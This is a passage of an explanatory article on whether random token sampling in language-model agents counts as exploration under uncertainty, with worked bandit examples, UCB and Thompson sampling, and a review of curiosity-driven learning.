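# Exploration and exploitation in language-model agents: does random token sampling count as exploring under uncertainty?

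## Exploration, ignorance and randomness in a language-model agent

The exploration–exploitation trade-off is the problem of dividing effort between actions that already look good and actions the decision-maker could learn from. It arises wherever someone has to learn about an environment from the consequences of their own choices, such as when a doctor allocates patients to treatments or a website operator chooses which advertisement to show. Decision scientists have worked on it since the Second World War, mostly in simple mathematical settings.

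More recently, people have applied the same vocabulary to language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. It becomes an agent when software treats its text as actions (a search, a command, a move in a game), carries them out, and adds the results to the text. Such agents usually pick their words partly at random, and many of their builders call this randomness exploration. In *STARK* (2025), for example, a team of agents refines small, speed-critical programs. The planning agent runs at a high randomness setting to generate novel strategies, and the agent that writes the code runs at a low one. Whether this counts as exploration depends on the meaning of the word, which comes from the study of gamblers and slot machines.

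### The bandit problem

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses among several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each machine ("arm") has its own fixed average payout, which the gambler does not know. In every round the gambler pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best given what the gambler knows, and exploration means pulling another arm to learn more about it.

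*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that pay 1 unit with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and otherwise nothing. The gambler starts with no idea of these rates and so expects 0.5 from each arm. If the gambler tries the worst arm first and it pays twice in a row, the estimate for that arm rises above 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.5, so a gambler who only exploits will pull it again. Over many pulls the estimate settles near the true 0.7, which is still above 0.5, and the gambler never discovers that both other arms pay better.

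Regret measures the cost of such a mistake. It is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If μₘₐₓ is the average payout of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm chosen in round t, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T · μₘₐₓ − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

The stuck gambler loses 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 per round, or 200 units in a thousand rounds, and the loss keeps growing linearly. Under a good rule, regret still grows because some exploration always goes to inferior arms, but the growth slows over time. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, cite Lai and Robbins's result that logarithmic growth in T is the best achievable. At the other extreme, the gambler never pulls the best arm again after some early round. Researchers call this a suffix failure, and *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) attributes it in purely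 greedy play to a complete lack of exploration.

### Two coins

The gambler's difficulty comes from ignorance, but a result can also be hard to predict because of chance. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) use two coins to separate the two. The player knows that one coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, but the player does not know which, and heads and tails are equally likely. The player's forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for both coins.

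The forecasts differ only when they cover two tosses together. With the fair coin, each of the four sequences (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails) has a probability of 25%. With the one-sided coin, heads-heads and tails-tails have a probability of 50% each, and the mixed sequences cannot occur. One toss of the one-sided coin therefore shows how every later toss will land, whereas the fair coin's next toss still has a 50% chance of heads even after a thousand tosses.

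Uncertainty about how the fair coin will land is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the environment and no observation removes it. More observations would remove the uncertainty about the one-sided coin, which is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge. Information gain is the amount by which an action's result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the environment. It is one bit for tossing the one-sided coin and zero for tossing the fair coin.

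A player who can act on this distinction can earn more. Suppose the player has 100 tosses, chooses a coin for each, and earns one unit per head. Staying with the fair coin earns 50 units on average. The better plan is to toss the one-sided coin first, stay with it if it shows heads, and switch to the fair coin if it shows tails. This earns 100 units half the time and an average of 49.5 otherwise, for an overall average of 74.75. Osband and colleagues point out that forecasts of single tosses could not lead a player to this plan, because they are the same for both coins.

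Most situations involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin that has been flipped only a few times. More flips would reduce the uncertainty about the coin's bias, but the next flip would still be uncertain even if the bias were known exactly. A single probability does not show how much of the uncertainty is of each kind. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about an image classifier that gives 50% to "rabbit" and 50% to "duck". The drawing may be ambiguous, or the network may have been trained on too few examples, and the output is the same either way.

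### Four rules for choosing

Of the many rules that bandit research has produced for balancing exploration against exploitation, four recur throughout the literature on language-model agents. One example from Russo and colleagues is enough to compare them. Arm 1 has paid out 600 times in 1,000 pulls, arm 2 has paid out 400 times in 1,000 pulls, and arm 3 has paid out twice in 5 pulls. Below, mᵢ is the average reward from arm i so far, nᵢ is the number of times the gambler has pulled it, t is the current round and K is the number of arms.

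Epsilon-greedy usually picks the arm with the highest mᵢ, but with a small probability ε it picks one of the K arms uniformly at random. It therefore picks the leading arm with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each other arm with probability ε/K.

Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, gives better-looking arms a higher probability:

P(i) = exp(mᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. When τ is near zero, the rule almost always picks the leading arm, and when τ is very high, it picks all arms equally often.

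The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds to each estimate a bonus for uncertainty. In the basic version, UCB1, the gambler tries every arm once and from then on takes the arm with the largest value of

mᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

The bonus shrinks as pulls of that arm accumulate. No random draw enters anywhere.

Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, uses the posterior, which is the set of probabilities the gambler assigns to each way the environment might be, given everything observed so far. The gambler draws one possible environment from the posterior and takes the action that is best in it. If arms pay 1 or 0 and all payout rates are equally likely at the start, the posterior for an arm with s successes and f failures is the Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. In each round, the gambler draws a payout rate for every arm from its own distribution and pulls the arm with the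 highest draw.

The table gives the rounded probability that each rule picks each arm in the next round. The top row shows plain greedy choice, which never explores, for comparison.

| Rule | Arm 1 (600 of 1,000) | Arm 2 (400 of 1,000) | Arm 3 (2 of 5) | Random? | Depends on epistemic uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | no | no |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 3% | yes | no |
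| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 79% | 11% | 11% | yes | no |
| UCB1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | no | yes |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 0% | 18% | yes | yes |

Arms 2 and 3 have both given a reward on 40% of pulls. Arm 2 has been pulled a thousand times and is almost certainly worse than arm 1, but arm 3 has been pulled only five times, so its true reward rate is still very uncertain. Epsilon-greedy and softmax use only the averages, so they treat the two arms alike. UCB1 adds a bonus of about 0.12 to arm 2 and 1.74 to arm 3, so it chooses arm 3. If arm 3 kept giving a reward 40% of the time, UCB1 would choose it for roughly 140 more pulls and then return to arm 1. Thompson sampling almost never chooses arm 2 and chooses arm 3 with probability 18%, which is also the posterior probability that arm 3 is the best of the three.

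Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading of Thompson sampling. The rule draws a payout *rate* from the posterior, not an *outcome*. After a thousand pulls, nearly all the rates drawn for arm 1 fall within 0.03 of 0.6. An outcome drawn for the same arm would still be 0 in 40% of cases, however long the gambler had studied it, because an outcome depends on the machine's randomness as well as the gambler's ignorance of the rate.

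### Random and epistemic are separate properties

The last two columns of the table contain every combination of yes and no, so a choice can be random, depend on what the chooser does not know, both, or neither. *Epistemic exploration* is action choice that depends on the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the environment, whether or not it is also random. *Directed exploration* is epistemic exploration that favours an option because it is uncertain or informative, as UCB's bonus does. *Undirected randomness* is variation in choice that does not depend on what the agent is uncertain about.

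Usage in the literature varies, most of all for Thompson sampling. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) counts it among the directed methods, whereas *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, a work on human and artificial decision-making, treats it as a refined form of random exploration. Both descriptions are fair, which is a good reason to treat directedness and randomness as separate properties. The first paper also provides a test for directedness by comparing two scenarios that differ only in how uncertain the agent is about the value of one action. A rule that behaves identically in both is undirected, even if its probabilities look gradual and sensible.

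Softmax fails that test, and Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) worked out the consequences in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*. In their example, one arm always pays one half, and the other pays 1 or 0 at random, with a slightly higher average. If the better arm's first pull pays 0 and the temperature falls too quickly, softmax may never return to it, and regret grows linearly. If the temperature falls too slowly, softmax keeps pulling the worse arm long after the estimates have become accurate. The best schedule depends on the gap between the arms and the length of the game, neither of which a gambler normally knows.

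Softmax is mathematically the same as adding a random number to every arm's score and choosing the arm with the highest total. The random numbers come from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with the same scale for every arm. The repair by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues keeps this noise but scales it for each arm by C/√nᵢ, where C is a constant, so arms that have been tried less get more noise. With C = 1, the scale in the record above is 0.03 for arm 1 and 0.45 for arm 3. With this change, regret grows only with the square of the logarithm of T.

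Undirected randomness can still be useful. Kuleshov and Precup compared popular rules on simulated bandits and found that epsilon-greedy and softmax, with fixed settings, beat the theoretically stronger UCB rules in most conditions. Theoretical guarantees about how regret grows over long runs do not determine which rule performs best in a short run. Because an undirected rule can explore well enough to earn a good reward, we cannot tell from a high score alone whether the exploration was directed.

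### From token to action

A language model also chooses by softmax, but its options are tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace how randomness in choosing tokens affects an agent's behaviour, using a customer-support agent that handles refunds.

The model takes in the prompt and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A softmax with temperature T turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities:

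p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In a toy example with four candidates, the logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. At T = 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and raises the probability of looking up the order to 86.9%. Raising T to 2 flattens the distribution, so the probability of looking up the order falls to 45.3% and the probability of denying the request rises to 7.9%. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software normally picks the most likely token at that setting.

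In the next step, token sampling, a pseudo-random number generator picks one token according to these probabilities, and the software appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the response is complete. Only the sampler is random by design. The network's computation is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, although Hydari and Iqbal note that servers that process many users' requests together can introduce tiny numerical differences. The choice between two nearly tied tokens can therefore vary between runs, even at temperature zero.

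A second, slower loop runs around this token loop. The software parses the finished text into an action, such as a call to the order database, and the environment returns an observation, such as the status of the order. The software adds both to the prompt, and the next round begins. The model's weights do not change during this process, so anything the agent learns during a task can affect its next action only through the longer prompt. Researchers call the resulting change in the model's predictions in-context learning.

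The token softmax has the same form as the bandit softmax, but it takes logits as input instead of estimated rewards. A logit is a score for how a text should continue, shaped by training on large amounts of writing and usually by further training on feedback. Changing the temperature rescales all logits alike, and nothing in the temperature formula counts observations or measures ignorance. The logits themselves, however, could in principle reflect what the agent does and does not know, because the model computes them from the entire prompt, which may include a full record of what the agent has tried.

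Some of the confusion over the word "exploration" comes from how researchers describe training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard description, in which each token is an action and the text so far is the state of the environment. Sampling a token then means sampling an action, so the paper lists temperature sampling as a method of exploration. But for an agent that issues commands to a database or moves through a building, sampling a token is not the same as sampling an action.

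The relevant distribution for such an agent is its action distribution, meaning the probabilities of its possible actions once the software has interpreted the generated text. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that parse into it. If a model writes "check the order" 40% of the time, "look up the order" 35% and "escalate" 25%, and the first two phrases trigger the same database call, the agent has two actions, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. Varied wording can therefore produce much less variety in actions. A small difference in wording can also change the action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one for customers whose status is "active" and one for customers whose status is "active" or "pending". The texts differ by a few characters, but the queries can return different customers.

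Researchers can't sum the probabilities of all possible texts, so they estimate the action distribution by sampling repeatedly. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024), they stopped the model after each token, let it finish the response 20 times from that point, and counted how often it chose each action. The counts show where in the text the model settles on an action. Raising the temperature in the same experiments did little to reduce the agent's commitment to one action.

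Many agents write out a "thought" before they act, and they can make much of the decision there. *ReflAct* (2025) reports the average entropy of the action distribution, a measure of its spread, for a small Llama model on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator. The entropy was 1.23 without a written thought and 0.30 with one, so little randomness remained in the choice of action once the thought was written. Agents that sample different thoughts may still act differently, so a full account of an agent's randomness has to cover both the thought and the action.

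### The question and four answers

The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether an agent's action distribution differs between two situations in which its estimates of its options are the same but its epistemic uncertainty differs, as with arms 2 and 3. If it does, the agent explores epistemically. The second is whether random token sampling contributes to that difference, or whether the agent would respond to its ignorance just as well at temperature zero. Sampling counts as a source of the exploration only if the draws themselves reflect the agent's uncertainty. Researchers have given, or their work supports, four answers.

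- Token sampling is only noise: Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents explore "stochastically", by varying the draws from a fixed function, without choosing actions for what their results would teach.
- Sampling can express uncertainty: Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, showed that an agent able to simulate sequences of outcomes accurately can use them for a form of Thompson sampling, and a language model is a machine for generating sequences.
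- Exploration happens in context, without sampling: a model that reads the record of its own attempts may shift its predictions towards untried options, much as UCB does, even when it always takes the likeliest token.
- Varied attempts are enough in practice: if an agent makes many different tries and something reliable picks out the ones that worked, it may find good solutions whether or not its variety had anything to do with ignorance.

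## The case that token sampling is only noise

The most sceptical of the four answers is that sampling tokens at random varies what an agent does without helping it find anything out. Amayuelas and colleagues make this case most fully, in a position paper that argues from the design of existing agents and reports no new experiments. One of the six authors, Jürgen Schmidhuber, has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, and the paper judges language-model agents by the standards of that older field.

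### A fixed function, sampled in different ways

A model's weights stay fixed during a task, so the function from text to token probabilities stays fixed too. The agent's builders can still change the input text and how software picks a token from the output probabilities.

Temperature affects the picking. So does best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and software keeps the one with the highest score. In tree search, software branches off several continuations, scores them and extends the promising ones. Retrieval works on the input, by fetching documents into the prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues write the resulting action distribution as

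π(a | x; φ) = f(p_θ(· | x), φ)

where p_θ is the model's function with weights θ, x is the prompt, φ stands for the sampling settings, and f is the procedure that turns token probabilities into actions. The prompt grows as the agent works and the builder may adjust φ, but θ stays the same throughout the episode.

They use "interaction-level exploration" to mean varying actions, prompts and settings around a fixed function, and "model-level adaptation" to mean that the part of the system that predicts the environment gets better at it during the episode. They accept that an agent that runs commands and reads the results is interacting with its environment. But they hold that curiosity requires adaptation as well as interaction, and that no sampler setting can produce adaptation.

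Yang and colleagues describe token sampling as the most basic form of exploration, but concede that temperature does not systematically encourage "structural or deep exploration". There is also some direct evidence from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), where changing the temperature made almost no difference to how often a model followed up on a solution file left in its environment.

Amayuelas and colleagues do not require the weights to change. They would accept a list of hypotheses in plain English, a database or a memory as the adapting part, provided that its predictions improve. They object that most current agents either have no such part or don't use it to choose the next action.

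### From surprise to learning progress

This standard comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. These rewards can be so rare that the program never finds one by chance. Researchers on artificial curiosity therefore add a reward that the program computes itself. It trains a world model, which predicts what the program will observe after each action, and earns the extra reward for actions that affect how good those predictions are.

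Schmidhuber's first version, from 1991, rewarded the agent for prediction error, so the agent went wherever its world model was most wrong. Rewarding prediction error can work well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments. The agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen, although the game score played no part in their training. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With a curiosity reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

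However, prediction error can be high either because the agent has more to learn or because the outcome is random. Of the two coins, an agent that seeks prediction error would keep tossing the fair one forever. Similarly, a television showing static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently.

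The first proposed solution, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), was to reward errors that shrink over time. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, set the two ideas side by side. If e(before) is the world model's error on an observation and e(after) is its error on the same observation after one training update, then

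prediction-error reward = e(before)

learning-progress reward = e(before) − e(after)

On average, an observer makes no progress on static, because updating on one random picture does not help predict the next. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) generalised the idea. It treats data as interesting while the observer is learning to predict or compress them better, and measures interest by the steepness of the learning curve.

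Learning progress is only known after the event, but an agent can also estimate in advance what an action would teach it. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, trained several world models on different parts of the agent's experience and scored each action by how much the models disagreed about its result:

score = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the forecasts

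For the one-sided coin, ignorance leads to conflicting forecasts. Suppose half the models are certain of heads and half are certain of tails. The average forecast is 50–50, with an entropy of one bit, while each separate forecast has an entropy of zero, so the score, which is the difference, is one bit. For the fair coin, all the models forecast 50–50 because the flip itself is random, so both entropies are one bit and the score is zero.

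Shyam and colleagues call this active exploration, in contrast to reactive methods, which find something new by chance and then return to it. They compared the two on a chain of 50 states, with the controls reversed in about half of them. Their agent had tried every possible move after about 15 episodes, whereas two reactive methods had tried 40% of the moves after 60 episodes. The chance of reaching the far end by random moves falls exponentially with the length of the chain.

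### Five conditions for a curious agent

Amayuelas and colleagues draw five conditions from this tradition. They argue that language-model agents need their own conditions because they work in codebases and scientific literatures, start with a lot of prior knowledge, and often have nobody to tell them what to predict. For the first four conditions, they also propose tests that an outsider could run without examining the system's internals.

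| Condition | What the system has to do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Maintain predictions of how the environment will respond to its actions | The agent predicts an action's result before acting, and testers score the prediction against the actual result |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions within the episode, because of what it observes there | After a controlled set of observations, errors on held-out cases fall by more than they do for a control agent that did not get the observations |
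| Act to learn | Choose actions with an eye to where its predictions should improve | Of two actions with similar value for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when testers remove the signal behind it |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left the prompt | Accuracy survives clearing the prompt if the agent's stored state remains, but not if testers erase that too |
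| Choose what to investigate | Find its own questions instead of receiving them | None |

A system that meets the first four is a curious agent "in the task-driven form". The fifth applies only in open-ended settings, where nobody has specified the problem.

Their example is an agent that studies a new material. A stochastic explorer samples varied hypotheses at a high temperature, tests them in arbitrary order, and adds the failures to its prompt. A curious explorer keeps several competing hypotheses and predicts the result of each candidate experiment under each hypothesis. It runs the most informative experiment, revises its hypotheses based on the result, and uses them to choose the next one.

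Suppose two hypotheses remain, that a material conducts electricity because of its crystal structure or because of an impurity. Measuring the same sample again would give the same result under both. Purifying the sample first would distinguish them, because only the impurity hypothesis predicts that the conductivity will disappear. The stochastic explorer may also choose that experiment, but it has no reason to run it first.

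Many methods that their inventors call curious fail one of these conditions. Some reward a model in training for writing text to which it assigns low probability. This reward measures uncertainty about the model's own output, and an agent can be unsure how to word a command yet predict exactly what the command will do. The agent Reflexion stores reflections on its failures, and Voyager builds a library of reusable code from earlier attempts. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, neither has a component that scores predictions about the environment, so expected learning can't influence what the agent does next. AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist, two systems for automated discovery, set their own subgoals but work within a problem that people have defined, so they do not meet the fifth condition.

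The conditions are not impossible to meet. WorldLLM meets the first four without changing the weights, according to the paper, and AutoDiscovery comes close to meeting the fifth.

An obvious objection is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to its experience. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that this training normally happens between episodes and before deployment, so it may improve the agent's general behavior but doesn't let the agent revise a prediction in response to something it observed a minute ago. They treat in-context learning as a borderline case that may meet the first two conditions but does not by itself meet the third or fourth.

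### The same average after 2 pulls and after 200

The objection that sampling ignores uncertainty is easiest to see in a choice between two arms. Arm A has paid out 60 times in 100 pulls. Arm B has paid out half the time, over 2 pulls in one record and 200 in the other. The table shows how likely each rule is to choose arm B next.

| Rule | B has paid 1 of 2 | B has paid 100 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
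| Softmax on the averages, τ = 0.1 | 27% | 27% |
| Thompson sampling, uniform priors | 36% | 5% |
| UCB1 | 100% | 0% |

Softmax uses only the difference between the averages, which is 0.1 in both records. The probability of choosing B is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(0.1/0.1)), or 27%, regardless of how many pulls each average is based on.

For Thompson sampling, arm A's posterior is Beta(61, 41), which is concentrated near 0.6. Arm B's posterior is Beta(2, 2) after 2 pulls and Beta(101, 101) after 200. Its mean is 0.5 in both cases, but its standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.035. The chance that arm B's draw beats arm A's therefore falls from about 36% to about 5%.

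No single temperature would make softmax reproduce both figures, because it would need about 0.17 for the short record and 0.03 for the long one. Someone who knew the pull counts could adjust the temperature to match, but the information about uncertainty would then come from that person. With more arms even this would fail, because a single temperature applies to all of them, including those the gambler already knows well.

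Random choice can respond to uncertainty. With C = 1, the modified softmax of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues would give arm B noise on a scale of 0.71 after 2 pulls and 0.07 after 200.

The waste grows with the number of options, as Russo and colleagues point out. If a gambler has 100 arms, one of them promising but little tried and 98 almost certainly bad, only one in a hundred of epsilon-greedy's random picks goes to the promising arm. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) raises the same objection to both epsilon-greedy and softmax, and finds the problem worst in difficult tasks with a continuous range of situations and actions, such as controlling a robot's movements.

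### Twenty correct moves in a row

Undirected randomness does far worse in the many tasks that give a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions than in a bandit, where every pull brings an immediate result. If a reward requires 20 correct choices between two moves, with no sign of progress on the way, a player who flips a coin each time succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million episodes.

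*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diver who starts at the top left of a square grid with N rows. Every move takes the diver down one row and either left or right. A chest at the bottom right is equally likely to contain treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a penalty of 1. The diver reaches the chest only by moving right N times, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The diver has two buttons, and the one that moves right varies from cell to cell, so the diver has to learn that too.

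A diver who only exploits never looks in the chest, because its expected value is zero and the journey carries a penalty. Softmax gets there only when its random deviations happen to take it right at every step, which takes on the order of 2^N dives, or more than 10¹⁵ for N = 50. Looking for information one step ahead doesn't help either. Once the diver knows what both buttons do in the first cell, moving right there brings a small penalty and no immediate information. The value of that move lies in what it lets the diver learn later, and Osband and colleagues call exploration that takes this into account "deep".

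Thompson sampling can explore deeply if the diver draws a hypothesis before each dive and keeps it until the end. On about half the dives, the diver draws the hypothesis that there is treasure, then moves right wherever the correct button is known and guesses elsewhere. Each of these dives reveals the buttons in at least one new cell on the route, so N of them are enough, and the expected total is at most 2N dives. For N = 20, that is at most 40 dives on average instead of a million. A diver who always assumes there is treasure needs at most 20 dives, and 10.5 on average.

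Raising the temperature does not help softmax in such cases, as an example in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) shows. Until the learner first reaches the reward, its estimates are equal for all actions, and softmax gives equal estimates equal probabilities at every temperature.

Randomness that reflects an agent's ignorance can still fail to test anything if the agent does not stick with a hypothesis long enough. Suppose the diver already knows all the buttons but redraws the hypothesis before every move. Each draw comes from the correct posterior, but "treasure" has to come up 20 times in a row, and the chance of that is again one in a million. Osband and colleagues make this criticism of an older algorithm that drew new estimates at every step.

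The argument applies less directly to language models because their tokens are not independent coin flips. If a model writes "I will go right every time", the sentence stays in the prompt and changes the probabilities of all the later moves, so one random draw could commit the agent to the whole route. To explore well, the agent would still have to give the untested plan a reasonable chance of being drawn, follow it to the end and give it up if the chest held a bomb. The sampler does not provide any of these behaviors, though the model might.

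Prior knowledge also makes long runs of correct moves more likely. An agent that has learned enough in training to get each move right 90% of the time will get 20 in a row right on 12% of its attempts. Random variation around a good first guess may then be enough to complete a task of that length. Prior knowledge only delays the exponential decline, though, and the same agent would get 200 moves in a row right less than once in a billion attempts.

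### Fixed weights and a changing record

The premise that a language-model agent's weights are fixed does not show that its choices ignore what it has yet to learn. UCB1's formula is also fixed, and the same record of pulls always leads to the same choice. UCB1 explores because the record changes and the formula uses the pull counts in it. A language-model agent's prompt can contain the same record.

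The pull-count argument has a similar gap. In the example, softmax received only the averages, whereas a language model computes its logits from the entire history. Suppose the model answers with a single token, A or B, at temperature 1. If the logit for A is 0.59 higher than the logit for B after the short record, the model chooses B 36% of the time. If it is 2.94 higher after the long record, the model chooses B 5% of the time. A model with these logits would match Thompson sampling in this example. The sampling method would be the same for both records, but the distribution would reflect the pull counts. If the difference between the logits were 1 for both records, the model would choose B 27% of the time in both cases, and the sampling would be only noise.

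Researchers can test directly which of these describes an actual model by showing it both records, sampling its choice many times for each, and comparing the frequencies. They can also infer a model's strategy from its decisions. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) does this by fitting statistical models of choice to the decisions that people and language models make in two-armed bandits.

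Amayuelas and colleagues allow for this possibility. They distinguish explicit systems, whose predictive component and rule for choosing actions can be inspected, from implicit ones, where the relevant computation may happen inside the network. For an implicit system that nobody has tested, they say, the right conclusion is that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". An ordinary agent made of a language model, a prompt and some tools is an implicit system. So for many of the agents in use, their main claim, that current agents do not explore curiously, is stronger than their own rule justifies. There is good support for the weaker claim that varied behaviour is no evidence that an agent is trying to learn something.

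Their tests would help settle the matter, but the test for acting to learn is hard to apply in full. Testers can check whether an agent prefers the more informative of two equally rewarding actions, but they can't easily remove the signal behind that preference if it is spread through the network's weights. The paper also acknowledges that good predictions are hard to attribute, because they may come from what the agent read in training and most current benchmarks score only its final result. The second test includes a control agent to separate the effect of that reading from other causes.

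### Curiosity and exploration

"Curiosity" also requires more than "exploration". An agent explores epistemically if its choice of action depends on what it does not know about the environment. An agent that spends fifty rounds running well-chosen experiments and uses every result has explored, even if it loses everything it learned when its prompt is cleared and so fails the retention condition. A gambler can likewise explore a row of slot machines without inventing new questions.

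The motives also differ. In the artificial-curiosity tradition, the agent values learning for its own sake, or at least receives a reward for it. The player with the two coins is exploring in the full sense, but tosses the one-sided coin first only because that raises the expected winnings from 50 to 74.75 units. Thompson sampling fits the conditions even less neatly, since it never calculates how informative an action would be.

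Showing that agents are not curious would therefore not settle whether they explore. Amayuelas and colleagues deny that agents explore curiously, but not that they explore. They defend the strict use of "curious" on practical grounds. Anyone who claims that a system is curious can state which conditions it meets, while loose usage makes the unsolved problem hard to state. This is a reasonable argument for a convention about the word, but it doesn't show how a given agent chooses its actions.

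Noise does not always do worse than curiosity, either. Bhaskara and Wang tested several methods on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which a world model could learn, and the cells in the other half showed new static on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's error on the learnable half.

| How the agent moved | Average error (lower is better) |
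|---|---|
| Seeking prediction error | 7.11 |
| Seeking one-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| At random | 2.35 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |

The agent that sought prediction error spent its time watching static, and its world model was no better than one that predicts "half black, half white" for every pixel, which would score 7.07. The agent that sought learning progress did much better but still worse than a random walk, because a single noisy observation poorly estimates how much is left to learn. The Curiosity-Critic method trains a second network to predict how much error will remain in each place once the world model has finished learning, and rewards only the error above that level.

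Bhaskara and Wang note that the random walk had an advantage here because the grid has no obstacles, so a wandering agent soon drifts into the learnable half. On the chain or in the diver's grid, the same behaviour would almost never reach the far end. Undirected randomness does little harm when useful discoveries are common and nearby, but it is a serious handicap when they require one long, specific sequence of actions.

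## The case that sampling can express uncertainty

The sceptical argument concerns agents that sample their next action. An agent could instead use its model to generate the outcomes of each action over many rounds, then choose its action based on them. The generated outcomes would vary more when the agent knew less, so the random draws would reflect its uncertainty. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a bandit algorithm and proves that it is a form of Thompson sampling. The paper traces the idea of reasoning only about observable outcomes to the statistician Bruno de Finetti's work in the 1930s.

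### Uncertainty as missing outcomes

Cai and colleagues treat a gambler's uncertainty as uncertainty about outcomes the gambler has not seen, whereas Bayesian methods usually treat it as uncertainty about a hidden quantity, such as an arm's payout rate. They imagine a table with one row for each arm and one column for each round. Each entry is what that arm would pay if the gambler pulled it in that round. A gambler who could see the whole table would have nothing left to explore. Each pull reveals one entry, and the rest stay hidden, including those for the arms not pulled in past rounds.

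To fill the gaps, the algorithm needs a sequence model, which gives the probabilities of an arm's next outcome from its earlier outcomes and any description of the arm. Language models do the same kind of prediction with tokens. In each round, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Copy the observed outcomes into a blank table.
2. Choose a missing entry, compute the probabilities of its possible values from the rest of that arm's row, and draw one value at random.
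3. Write the value into the table and treat it as real when generating the next entry. Continue until the table is full.
4. Pull the arm with the highest average in the completed table.
5. Record the actual outcome and throw away the generated ones.

Generation is autoregressive, meaning each new value depends on the values already generated. The algorithm uses this dependence to turn random draws into a measure of ignorance.

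### A table completed by hand

Suppose a gambler plays a game with two arms and six rounds, in which every pull pays 1 or 0. The sequence model can be a formula that gives the next outcome in a row a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) of being a reward, where n is the number of outcomes in the row so far and s is the number of those that are rewards. This forecast is correct when all payout rates are equally likely at the start. After four rounds, the gambler has seen these outcomes:

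| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| Arm B | ? | ? | ? | 0 | ? | ? |

Before round 5, the algorithm generates the eight missing entries. One possible set of draws is this:

| Missing entry | Probability of a reward | Value drawn |
|---|---|---|
| A, round 4 | 3/5 = 60% | 0 |
| A, round 5 | 3/6 = 50% | 1 |
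| A, round 6 | 4/7 = 57% | 0 |
| B, round 1 | 1/3 = 33% | 1 |
| B, round 2 | 2/4 = 50% | 1 |
| B, round 3 | 3/5 = 60% | 1 |
| B, round 5 | 4/6 = 67% | 0 |
| B, round 6 | 4/7 = 57% | 1 |

Arm A now has 3 rewards in 6 rounds and arm B has 4, so the gambler pulls arm B, even though its only real pull paid nothing.

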